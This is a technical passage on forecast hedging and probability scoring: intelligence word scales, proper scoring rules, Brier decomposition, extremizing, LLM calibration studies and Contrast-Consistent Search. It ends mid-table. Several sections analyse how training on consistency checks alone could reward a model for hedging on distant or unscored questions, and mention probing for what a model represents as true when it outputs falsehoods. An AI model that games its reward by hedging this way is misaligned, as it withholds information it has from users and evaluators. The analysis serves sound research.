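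A probability also doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. Suppose two analysts both give a coup a 60 percent chance. One has years of records on similar governments, and the other has a single informant. The second estimate could change completely tomorrow, and a policymaker would want to know that. Intelligence agencies call the strength of the evidence behind an estimate analytic confidence. An analyst who reports low confidence in a 60 percent forecast can be honestly describing weak evidence.

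### Official word scales

Official scales try to give probability words fixed meanings. Kent and his colleague Max Foster made an early one. They first tried to attach odds to 11 phrases, but found the distinctions too fine for the evidence they had. They then started from the odds and settled on five phrases. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that this gave language a false precision, and he gave up on putting the scale in every estimate. When the CIA later republished Kent's essay, it acknowledged in the introduction that his efforts "did not prevail".

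Congress responded to the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs by requiring reviews, in 2004, of whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty properly, according to a paper from the National Intelligence University. The current US rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. In Britain, Defence Intelligence developed a "probability yardstick" in the early 2000s and now uses its language in public updates on the war in Ukraine, according to the UK government. The government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains the current version of the yardstick.

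| Phrase | Kent, 1964 | US, 2015 | UK, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 95% to under 100% |
| Highly or very likely | same as "almost certain" | 80–95% | 80–90% |
| Likely or probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 55–75% |
| Even chance | 40–60% | 45–55% | no phrase |
| Realistic possibility | not allowed | not listed | 40% to under 50% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 25–35% |

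A defined scale leaves much less room for reinterpretation. On the US scale, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. An analyst who uses it can still claim to have meant 80 percent if the event happens, but can claim no less than 55 percent if it doesn't, which gives a Brier score of 0.30. The UK scale has no phrase for exactly 50 percent, so analysts have to lean one way even when the evidence is evenly balanced.

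Both countries also discourage vagueness directly. Directive 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong", and to be clear about the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome. The UK guidance warns against sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen". Both documents treat confidence separately from probability, and the directive bans putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

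The scales help only if analysts use them. The US agencies' 2017 report on Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election explained the official scale, but Friedman and colleagues note that its key judgments used none of the scale's terms. They gave confidence levels instead. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence. Readers couldn't tell whether that agency thought the claim was less probable or the evidence for it was weaker.

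Readers also have to know what the phrases mean. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in the 1960s. They broadly agreed on what "probable" meant but not on "possible" or "might", and the policy officers tended to assume lower odds than the analysts did.

Defining probability words doesn't fully solve this. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested the word scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "very likely" as above 90 percent. Readers typically took the phrase to mean a probability well below that, even when they could look up the definition. A cautious analyst's forecast may therefore move toward 50 percent when the analyst writes it and again when someone reads it. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the percentage range beside the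 phrase. Analysts could do this with either official scale without claiming more precision than the scale has.

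## Why scoring rules cannot punish hedging without outcomes

Forecasters who must give a number and a date cannot rely on loose wording, but they can still hedge by saying 50 percent. A good scoring rule gives those who know better a worse score on average for that answer, but no rule can do this unless someone finds out what happened.

### What a hedge costs when the outcome is known

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports r. The Brier score will be (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects a loss of

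p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event, and the forecaster can't reduce it. The second is the extra loss from reporting something other than p. A forecaster who believes 0.8 but reports 0.5 adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the expected loss, raising it from 0.16 to 0.25.

For any scoring rule, let S(r, p) be the loss that someone who believes p expects from reporting r. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a rule as proper if S(p, p) ≤ S(r, p) for every p and r, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when r = p. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. With natural logarithms, the same hedge adds 0.19 to the expected loss.

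Rules that look like the Brier score can fail this test. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give the example of scoring by the plain gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square. Someone who believes 0.6 then expects a loss of 0.48 from saying 0.6, 0.47 from saying 0.65, and only 0.40 from claiming certainty. Raising the gap to the fourth power has the opposite effect. Someone who believes 0.8 does best by saying about 0.61, so the wrong formula can reward hedging even when the outcome is known.

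Meteorologists, who developed much of this theory, define hedging as stating a probability other than the one you believe (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008). *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) notes that proper rules remove any expected gain from doing this. The definition leaves out forecasters whose beliefs are too timid for their evidence, but the Brier score penalizes them too. If the evidence supports a probability of q and the forecaster states r, the average loss over many such events is q(1 − q) + (r − q)², whatever the forecaster believes. Training on outcomes therefore favors the answer that the evidence supports, even if the model has nothing we would call a belief.

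### Without outcomes, one answer is best for everyone

Now suppose the grader computes a loss L from the reports alone. L could be a violation score, a penalty for answers near 0.5, or any combination of the two. It has the same value whether or not the event happens, so the expected loss from reporting r is

pL(r) + (1 − p)L(r) = L(r).

L doesn't depend on the forecaster's belief p, so the same report minimizes it for a forecaster who believes 0.8 and for one who believes 0.3. Under a strictly proper rule, the first would do best by reporting 0.8 and the second by reporting 0.3, so L can't be strictly proper. It can be proper only if it is constant, because properness requires both L(0.8) ≤ L(0.3) and L(0.3) ≤ L(0.8), and likewise for every other pair of beliefs.

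The argument holds for any number of questions. If r is a list of answers to a thousand related questions, L(r) still doesn't vary with what the forecaster believes about them. A violation score gives every coherent list zero, so forecasters with coherent beliefs can report them without penalty. But they would score just as well by reporting a different coherent list, including one that gives every possible world equal weight. A reward for sharpness would break this tie in the same way for everyone. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes sharpness as a property of the forecasts only, so the reward would also give a forecaster who believes 0.5 a reason to claim certainty.

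The proof covers only scores computed from one forecaster's own reports. Other forecasters' answers may be correlated with the truth, which is why some methods score answers against those of peers. The proof also concerns the best possible report, which training may never reach. A model usually starts consistency training with informative answers, and training may end with coherent answers close to those. The information in them then comes from the model's earlier training, and the violation score does not reward keeping it.

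### What coherence does guarantee

Coherence still has value. Predd and colleagues considered forecasts for a finite list of events, scored by adding up the losses under a continuous, strictly proper rule. One forecast dominates another if its total loss is lower in every possible world. They proved that every incoherent forecast is dominated by some coherent one, and that no forecast dominates a coherent one. De Finetti had studied the same question for the Brier score. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, Pruss (2021) later replaced continuity with a weaker condition and proved that condition optimal.

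The table shows the total Brier loss for three pairs of answers about the Clean Rivers Bill. The first pair is incoherent because its two answers add up to 1.2.

| Becomes law | Does not become law | Total loss if it does | Total loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The second pair's total Brier loss is 0.02 lower than the first's, whatever happens to the bill. If we plot each pair as a point on a graph, the two possible worlds are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between them. The total Brier loss is the squared distance from the forecast to the actual world. The point on the line nearest to (0.8, 0.4) is (0.7, 0.3), and by Pythagoras' theorem, moving there cuts the squared distance to both ends by 0.02. With more events, the line becomes a solid shape with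 a corner for each possible world. Dragonevskiy extends the result to partial checks, showing that moving to the nearest forecast that satisfies only some of the checks also lowers the total Brier loss in every world.

The guarantee applies only to the total loss, so the loss on a single question can still rise. If the bill becomes law, lowering the first answer from 0.80 to 0.70 raises the loss on that question from 0.04 to 0.09, while the loss on the negated question falls from 0.16 to 0.09. This may help explain why the wrapper that Paleka and colleagues built around GPT-4o-mini became less accurate when it enforced the negation rule.

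A lower Brier loss also doesn't always mean more answers on the right side of 50 percent. When Dragonevskiy adjusted an untrained model's answers to 412 statements until they were coherent, accuracy rose from 52.7 to 61.2 percent on pairs of opposites but fell from 50.0 to 46.8 percent on pairs of paraphrases. Suppose a model gives a true statement a probability of 0.40 in one wording and 0.55 in another. Replacing both with their average, 0.475, lowers the total loss but puts both answers on the wrong side.

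The theorem gives no reason to move an incoherent forecast to 0.5. The only coherent forecasts that beat the contradictory pair whether or not the bill passes give it a chance of between about 0.684 and 0.707. If the bill's real chance is 0.7, the contradictory pair has an expected loss of 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the hedge. A violation score would still rank the hedge above the contradictory pair and equal to the corrected pair.

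The theorem also gives no basis for choosing between two coherent forecasts. Here are the losses on the plain question alone for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.8.

| Report | Loss if the event happens | Loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Neither report has the lower loss both when the event happens and when it doesn't. Saying 0.8 has the lower expected loss if the event's probability is above 0.65, but a coherence check can't determine whether it is. Coherence therefore removes only the loss that a forecaster could have avoided however events turned out.

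### Incoherence as evidence of error

Incoherent answers prove that a model has made an error, so a violation score gives a minimum for that error without any outcomes. If a model's probabilities that a bill will pass and that it won't add up to 1.2, at least one of them is wrong by 0.1 or more, whatever the bill's real chance. If they add up to exactly 1, the minimum is zero, though the actual error can be much larger. A model that answers 0.5 to both questions has a violation score of zero, even if the bill is certain to pass and each answer is off by 0.5.

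Dragonevskiy argues from the domination result that a Dutch-book penalty doesn't conflict with accuracy, because the most accurate forecast is coherent. That is right, but the hedge is also coherent, so the penalty doesn't favor the accurate forecast over the hedge. Dragonevskiy's argument assumes that training also includes an anchor set, a group of questions with known answers.

Violation scores can still help to compare models that nobody has trained on the checks, because the impossibility argument is only about incentives.

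### When only some questions have outcomes

Developers usually know at least some outcomes. Suppose that after the model has answered, a grader randomly selects each question for scoring with probability s. Saying 0.5 while believing p then raises the expected loss by s(p − 0.5)². With s = 0.05 and a belief of 0.8, the increase is 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.0045. This is small, but honest reporting still minimizes expected loss. The grader can multiply each scored loss by 20 to bring the increase back to 0.09.

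Multiplying the losses doesn't reduce the role of luck, but scoring more questions does. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.8 on every question and the events are independent. Over 10 scored questions, a model that always answers 0.5 has about a 12 percent chance of scoring better than one that always answers 0.8. Over 50 questions, the chance is below 1 percent.

Luck also matters to forecasters who care more about winning than about a low average loss. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 who thinks the next US presidential election is a coin flip. To top a ranking of forecasters on questions about US politics in 2025, this person may do best to pick a winner and base every other forecast on that guess. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it rewards honesty only on average.

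Training on outcomes has the same problem. If a die comes up six, a forecast that gave six a 100% chance scores better than one that gave it a one-in-six chance. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much this matters by training a small model on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward depended on the correct answer. In another, Levy treated that answer as the percentage chance of heads, flipped a coin with those odds, and based the reward on the result. Of the two runs with coin flips, one came closer to the results of training on the correct answers, and the other came closer to those of a model rewarded only for the format of its answers.

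When the signal is this noisy, a model may learn only how often events of each kind happen. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that outcome rewards may encourage such base-rate answers in some set-ups. These answers are hedges if the model has more specific evidence that it isn't using.

Whether a question is scored must also not depend on its outcome. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that a proper scoring rule becomes improper if its weight varies with the outcome. If an event has probability a of being scored when it happens and b when it doesn't, a forecaster who believes the event has probability p does best by reporting pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). Suppose a grader hears about every coup but confirms only a quarter of the cases without one. A forecaster who believes the probability of a coup is 0.2 then does best by reporting 0.5.

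Something similar happens in real datasets. The question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can be settled before 2036 only if the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of questions in one forecasting dataset had resolved early. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of evaluation.

Even if the grader avoids this, the formula s(p − 0.5)² assumes the model can't tell which questions the grader will score. In forecasting it often can, because the question includes a date. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions resolve this week and the rest in 2035. For now, the chance of being scored is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, so a model that answers the 50 honestly and says 0.5 to the other 950 gets the same score as one that answers all 1,000 honestly.

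Training on near-term questions is an obvious choice for developers who don't want to wait for outcomes. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) combined questions from prediction markets with generated ones that resolved three to seven days after the forecast. Training on near-term questions doesn't by itself reward hedging on distant ones, and a habit of committing may well carry over to them. But if training also penalizes inconsistency on all 1,000 questions, hedging on the 950 distant ones can lower that penalty without lowering the model's score on the other 50.

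A lottery works better when correct answers are hard but not impossible to get. If an expert needs a day to check each answer, the developer can have the model answer every question and then randomly draw 5 percent of them for checking, so nothing in a question indicates whether it will be drawn.

Developers cannot use a lottery to get outcomes from 2035, but they can ask a model about past years as if those years were still in the future. The outcomes of long-range questions are then available immediately, though the test works only if the model doesn't already know them and can't infer them from the test itself. Paleka and colleagues give the example "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" A model that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not be known until 2026, when she would have turned 100.

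### Substitutes for outcomes

A developer can also score distant forecasts against a stand-in that is available sooner, such as a market price. If the loss is the squared gap between the report and the stand-in, the best report is the stand-in's expected value given all the model's evidence. That value equals the probability the evidence supports only if the stand-in is right on average, given that same evidence.

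Market prices are probably the best of these stand-ins. Hedging on a question priced at 0.8 incurs a penalty of 0.09, and the developer doesn't have to wait for the event. Levy trained small models on current prices for the 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no questions on Polymarket, a prediction market. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, matched the market prices more closely than Claude Sonnet 3.5 did. But Levy also measured success against those prices, so the result shows that the model learned to agree with the market, not that it forecasts events better. The models also received summaries of information from the web, which may have mentioned the market's odds.

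A model with evidence that the market price doesn't reflect loses reward for using it. If its evidence supports 0.9 and the price is 0.6, answering 0.9 reduces its reward by 0.09. Even heavily traded markets miss information. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a forecasting system built on language models that was slightly less accurate than prices in such markets, but a blend of the two that gave the system's forecasts about a third of the weight was more accurate than either alone. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore recommends using prices alongside outcomes, and suggests giving less weight to markets with few participants.

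Prediction market prices are least reliable for distant events. Someone who buys a ticket that pays $1 in 2035 must wait nine years for the money. At 4 percent interest, that dollar is worth about 70 cents today. Unless the exchange pays interest on stakes, traders have little reason to push the price above 70 cents even if the event is certain, so a model trained on that price would learn to hedge.

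A developer could also use later forecasts in place of outcomes, for example by scoring today's forecast for 2035 against one made next year, when more is known. If the later forecaster is honest and has all the model's current evidence, the model should expect the later forecast to equal, on average, its own honest probability. But if the same model makes both forecasts, the comparison is just another coherence check, because the model can give 0.5 each time without penalty.

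Scoring a model against a stronger model's answers rewards it for copying those answers, including their hedges. If the stronger model moves its probabilities halfway to 0.5, it outputs 0.65 when the evidence supports 0.8. The weaker model then gets its best score by also outputting 0.65, and would receive a squared-error penalty of 0.0225 for outputting 0.8. This method also can't score the strongest model available, since there is no better model to compare it with.

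## Measuring hedging with calibration, resolution and sharpness

When outcomes are available, hedging raises a model's expected Brier score, but so do overconfidence and lack of information. A score of 0.24 could come from uninformative forecasts or from informative ones that are too confident. Splitting the score into parts helps to tell these cases apart.

### Splitting the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy gave the standard way to do this, as Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*. First, group the forecasts by the probability they state. Suppose that nₖ of the N forecasts state the probability fₖ, and a share oₖ of the events in that group happen. The share of all N events that happen, called the base rate, is o. Then

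Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome variance.

| Term | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² / N | Gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies |
| Resolution | Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)² / N | How far the groups' frequencies differ from the base rate |
| Outcome variance | o(1 − o) | Brier score from always stating the base rate |

A good forecaster has a low calibration error and a high resolution. The outcome variance depends only on the events.

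Suppose 40 of 100 events happen. One forecaster always says 0.5 and another always says 0.4. A third says 0.1 for 50 events, of which 5 happen, and 0.7 for the other 50, of which 35 happen.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 or 0.7 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

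If 40 percent of events happen, a forecaster who always says 0.4 is perfectly calibrated but never distinguishes a likely event from an unlikely one. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call such a forecaster "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows the base rate. A forecaster who always says 0.5 is calibrated only if half the events happen.

In a set of negation pairs, exactly half the statements come true. If an evaluator asks about 100 events and their opposites, 100 of the 200 statements come true, so a model that answers 0.5 every time has a calibration error of zero. Calibration means little on its own because this model also has zero resolution.

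Resolution can also mislead on questions written for a coherence check. In the stock study by Andrews and Sarkar, a forecaster who gave each of the four ranges equal weight would be perfectly calibrated over the 14 events and have a resolution of 0.036. That resolution comes from the wording of the questions, because events that cover three ranges happen more often than events that cover one, whatever the stock does. If the evaluator compares only events that cover the same number of ranges, the resolution falls to zero.

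DeGroot and Fienberg also cite a theorem that a coherent forecaster must be calibrated with probability 1. That probability is the forecaster's own, so coherent forecasters must expect to be calibrated, but their coherence doesn't guarantee that they will be.

### Two kinds of hedge

Suppose the third forecaster hedges by moving every answer halfway to 0.5, so that 0.1 becomes 0.3 and 0.7 becomes 0.6. The two groups still contain the same events, so resolution stays at 0.09. The calibration error rises from 0 to 0.025, and the Brier score from 0.15 to 0.175.

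If the forecaster hedges by saying 0.4 every time instead, the calibration error stays at zero, but the resolution also falls to zero and the Brier score rises to 0.24. This hedge raises the Brier score more than the first, but a test of calibration alone would not detect it.

Poor resolution is also harder to repair than poor calibration. As the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain, statistical adjustment can correct calibration but cannot improve resolution. With enough past outcomes, a user can learn to read the first hedger's 0.3 as 0.1 and 0.6 as 0.7, but if two groups of events all received the same answer, the user cannot tell them apart from the answers alone.

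Researchers sometimes instruct models to fall back on the base rate. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) uses a prompt that requires a model to give a probability "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES" and to pick the base rate if it can't answer. The base rate is a sensible answer when a model has no other information, and it is usually better than 0.5. But a model that gives the base rate too readily will look well calibrated while leaving out information it has.

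### Sharpness and refinement

Sharpness measures how far forecasts are from the noncommittal middle of the probability scale. One simple version is the average squared distance from 0.5, which ranges from 0 for a forecaster who always says 0.5 to 0.25 for one who says only 0 or 1. Unlike calibration and resolution, sharpness can be computed without knowing the outcomes.

If a forecaster is calibrated, events given a probability f produce an average Brier score of

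f(1 − f) = 0.25 − (f − 0.5)².

A calibrated forecaster's Brier score is therefore 0.25 minus sharpness. The forecaster who says 0.1 or 0.7 has a sharpness of 0.10 and a Brier score of 0.15. Among calibrated forecasters, the sharper one always has the better score.

DeGroot and Fienberg compare calibrated forecasters without choosing a scoring formula. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if someone who saw only A's forecasts could randomly alter them to produce calibrated forecasts with the same distribution as B's. For example, suppose A says 0.1 and 0.7 equally often. We could replace 0.1 with 0.2 five times out of six and with 0.6 otherwise, and replace 0.7 with 0.6 five times out of six and with 0.2 otherwise. The new forecasts are still calibrated but contain less information. Among calibrated forecasters, the least refined always states the base rate, and the most refined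 is always certain and right.

Some pairs of forecasters can't be ranked by refinement. Suppose C gives a probability of 0 to 15 of the 100 events and 1 to another 10, is right about all 25, and gives 0.4 to the other 75. C is more useful than A to someone who acts only when nearly certain, but A is more useful to someone who acts whenever an event is more likely than not, because A identifies 50 such events and C only 10. A proper scoring rule must still rank the two, and A has the better Brier score, 0.15 against C's 0.18. DeGroot and Fienberg proved that every strictly proper score can be split into a calibration part and a refinement part. For the Brier score, the refinement part is the outcome variance minus the resolution.

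In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) turned these ideas into a rule for judging forecasts: maximize sharpness subject to calibration. They used a simulation of 10,000 rounds to show why calibration isn't enough. In each round, a computer drew a number representing current conditions, then an outcome scattered around it. The ideal forecaster knew the current conditions, while the "climatological" forecaster knew only the long-run spread of outcomes.

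| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% range | Average width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |

Both forecasters look calibrated, but the climatological one's ranges are about 40 percent wider. The same measures can also reveal ranges that are wider than necessary. When Gneiting and colleagues tested methods of forecasting wind speed at an American wind farm, one method's 50 percent ranges contained the actual speed 55.6 percent of the time, so they were somewhat too wide.

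A forecaster can easily be sharp without being calibrated. Suppose one picks 40 of our 100 events at random, declares them certain, and declares the other 60 impossible. These forecasts have the highest possible sharpness, 0.25, so this forecaster would look like the best of the group before the outcomes are known. But on average the forecasts' resolution is about zero and their Brier score is 0.48, almost twice as bad as always saying 0.5.

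Even when the evaluator has outcomes, the rule depends on how strictly the evaluator tests calibration. Gneiting and colleagues described the rule as a conjecture, and they constructed forecasts that pass a weak test of calibration but are sharper than the ideal forecaster's.

### Finding a hedge in past forecasts

A calibration curve plots the actual frequency of events against their stated probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. If a forecaster hedges by shrinkage, the curve is steeper than the diagonal. In the example, events given 0.3 happen 10 percent of the time and events given 0.6 happen 70 percent of the time. The frequency rises by 0.6 while the stated probability rises by 0.3, so the slope is 2. An overconfident forecaster's curve has a slope below 1.

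Another test is to push the forecasts outward and see whether the Brier score improves. This is called extremizing. A common formula, used by Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, is

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

It raises the odds to the power a, so any a above 1 moves a forecast away from 0.5. The table applies a = 2 to three forecasters who sort the 100 events into the same two groups.

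| Stated probabilities | Slope | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or 0.6 (hedged) | 2.0 | 0.175 | 0.152 |
| 0.1 or 0.7 (calibrated) | 1.0 | 0.150 | 0.164 |
| 0.05 or 0.9 (overconfident) | 0.7 | 0.171 | 0.196 |

Only the hedger improves. The evaluator should choose *a* on one set of questions and test it on another, since the value that works best on a few past questions may do so largely by luck.

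Pushing forecasts away from 0.5 can make them less accurate if the forecaster hedges toward some other number. Suppose only 10 percent of events of a certain kind happen, and a model with evidence for 0.3 hedges to 0.2. With a = 2, the formula turns 0.2 into 0.06, which is further from 0.3. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes a more precise method, which moves forecasts away from a prior probability, here the 10 percent base rate. Neither test can detect a model that always states the base rate, because its calibration curve is a single point on the diagonal.

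Small samples also inflate a forecaster's measured resolution. If a model picks one of ten probabilities at random for each of 100 events, and the events are grouped by the probability picked, the groups' outcome frequencies will differ by chance. Measured resolution will then average about 0.02 when the base rate is 40 percent. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, the split therefore overstates how good a recalibrated forecast could be. An evaluator needs either several hundred resolved questions or fewer groups to detect a small loss of resolution.

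### Why averages look hedged when nobody hedged

The best evidence on extremizing comes from human forecasters, and researchers usually average their answers. The average can be underconfident even if every forecaster is calibrated. In an extreme case from DeGroot and Fienberg, one forecaster is always certain and right, and another always states the base rate. If the base rate is 0.4, their average is 0.7 whenever the event happens and 0.2 whenever it doesn't.

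Baron and colleagues give two reasons why this happens in practice. The first is random error near the ends of the scale. If the evidence supports 0.99, a forecaster can err upward by at most 0.01 but downward by much more, so the mean forecast ends up below 0.99. The median avoids this problem because half the errors still fall on each side.

The second reason, which affects the median too, is that each forecaster lacks some of the group's information. Suppose two people start at 0.5 and see independent clues, each of which justifies a probability of 0.7. Their average is 0.7, but someone who saw both clues would have odds of (7/3)², or a probability of about 0.84. Extremizing the average with a = 2 gives the same probability. If both people had seen the same clue, 0.7 would be right. How much to extremize an average therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

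Baron and colleagues tested this on the first year of the IARPA forecasting tournament, in which 1,973 people forecast international events. For each of 80 questions with two possible answers, they split forecasters by self-rated expertise on the subject. They then found the value of *a* that gave each kind of average the best Brier score.

| Self-rated expertise | Average used | Best a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
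|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| High | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Low | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Low | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both explanations. Means needed more extremizing than medians, and the less expert group, whose members presumably knew they were missing more information, needed more than the experts. As noted earlier, members of the tournament's winning team were individually slightly overconfident, so timidity can't explain why their averages needed extremizing.

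The gains in the table are probably somewhat too large. Baron and colleagues chose the value of *a* using the same questions on which they measured the improvement, and they left out one question where the average was on the wrong side of 0.5, which extremizing would have made worse. But they fitted only one number to 80 questions, which leaves little room for overfitting. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) also found that a one-parameter formula beat several common ways of combining forecasts, using forecasts from over 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events. Extremizing isn't always right, though. Baron and colleagues mention later cases where the best *a* was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already much too extreme.

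Developers often average several answers from the same language model. Those answers mostly draw on the same information, so the second reason for extremizing hardly applies. Random error near 0 and 1 is still a reason to extremize, because it can make the average look hedged when the individual answers aren't.

### Are language models underconfident or overconfident?

The evidence is mixed and depends on the model and the questions. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, moving GPT-5.1's forecasts farther from 0.5 made them less accurate, which suggests the model hedged little, if at all.

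Other recent tests found clear overconfidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested several models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. It reports the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and a skill score that is positive only if the model's Brier score beats a simple reference forecast.

| Model | Right answers | Average gap | Brier score | Skill |
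|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.120 | 0.227 | 0.057 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.298 | 0.347 | −0.446 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.297 | 0.346 | −0.437 |

These figures imply a Brier score of about 0.24 for the reference, the same as always stating the base rate if 40 percent of the events happened. Claude was the only model to beat it. Kimi-K2 was right more often than the 60 percent achievable by always answering "no", so it seems to have had some useful information. But its calibration error must have been at least 0.10, which more than cancelled the benefit, and it would have scored better by answering 0.5 to every question.

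GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning was the worst calibrated model, with an average gap of 0.395. The paper concludes that reasoning harms calibration, but comparing different companies' models can't establish that. A better test would give the same model more or less time to reason.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found an even larger gap when a model forecast its own success. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematics problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average forecast was 61.7 percent, but it settled only 10.3 percent. Its Brier score was 0.351, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50 percent and about 0.09 for always forecasting the actual success rate.

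The model tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve, so its forecasts contained some information even though they were far too high. The way it chose the problems doesn't account for the gap, since a calibrated forecaster would succeed at least half the time on problems it rated at 50 percent or more. But because of that choice, the study can't show whether the model is also wrong about problems it considers hopeless, or whether it would be as overconfident about elections.

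Difficulty may explain part of the disagreement between studies. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on a range of tasks other than event forecasting. The models were overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. This would happen if a model's confidence varied less than its accuracy. Suppose a model is always 75 percent confident, but is right 55 percent of the time on hard questions and 95 percent of the time on easy ones. It would look perfectly calibrated on an equal mix of the two, even though it hedges on every easy question. Evaluators should draw separate calibration curves for easy and hard questions, and judge difficulty by something other than the model's own answers, such as how well people did on the same questions.

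Overconfidence also makes it harder to judge consistency training, because shrinkage can then improve accuracy as well as coherence. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0 to the events that happen 10 percent of the time in our example and 1 to those that happen 70 percent of the time. Its Brier score is 0.20. If training moves these answers to 0.2 and 0.8, the score improves to 0.16, and any negation errors shrink by 40 percent. The model's resolution is still 0.09, but a developer who looks only at the improvements might conclude that it has learned something about the events.

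## Penalties for uninformative answers when no outcomes are known

A developer who has no known outcomes can still discourage noncommittal answers by adding an informativeness penalty, a term in the training objective that increases as answers become less committed. A penalty computed from a model's answers alone can't be a proper scoring rule, so it favors the same answers whatever the evidence supports. It replaces hedges with other answers that may or may not be true.

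### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method for finding out what a language model represents as true, even when it outputs something false. CCS leaves the language model unchanged and trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text).

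The model reads each question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each version a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true. If these numbers are p⁺ and p⁻, the loss is

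[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The consistency loss, on the left, is the squared negation error. By itself it would let the probe answer 0.5 to everything, so Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss on the right.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
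| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.045 |

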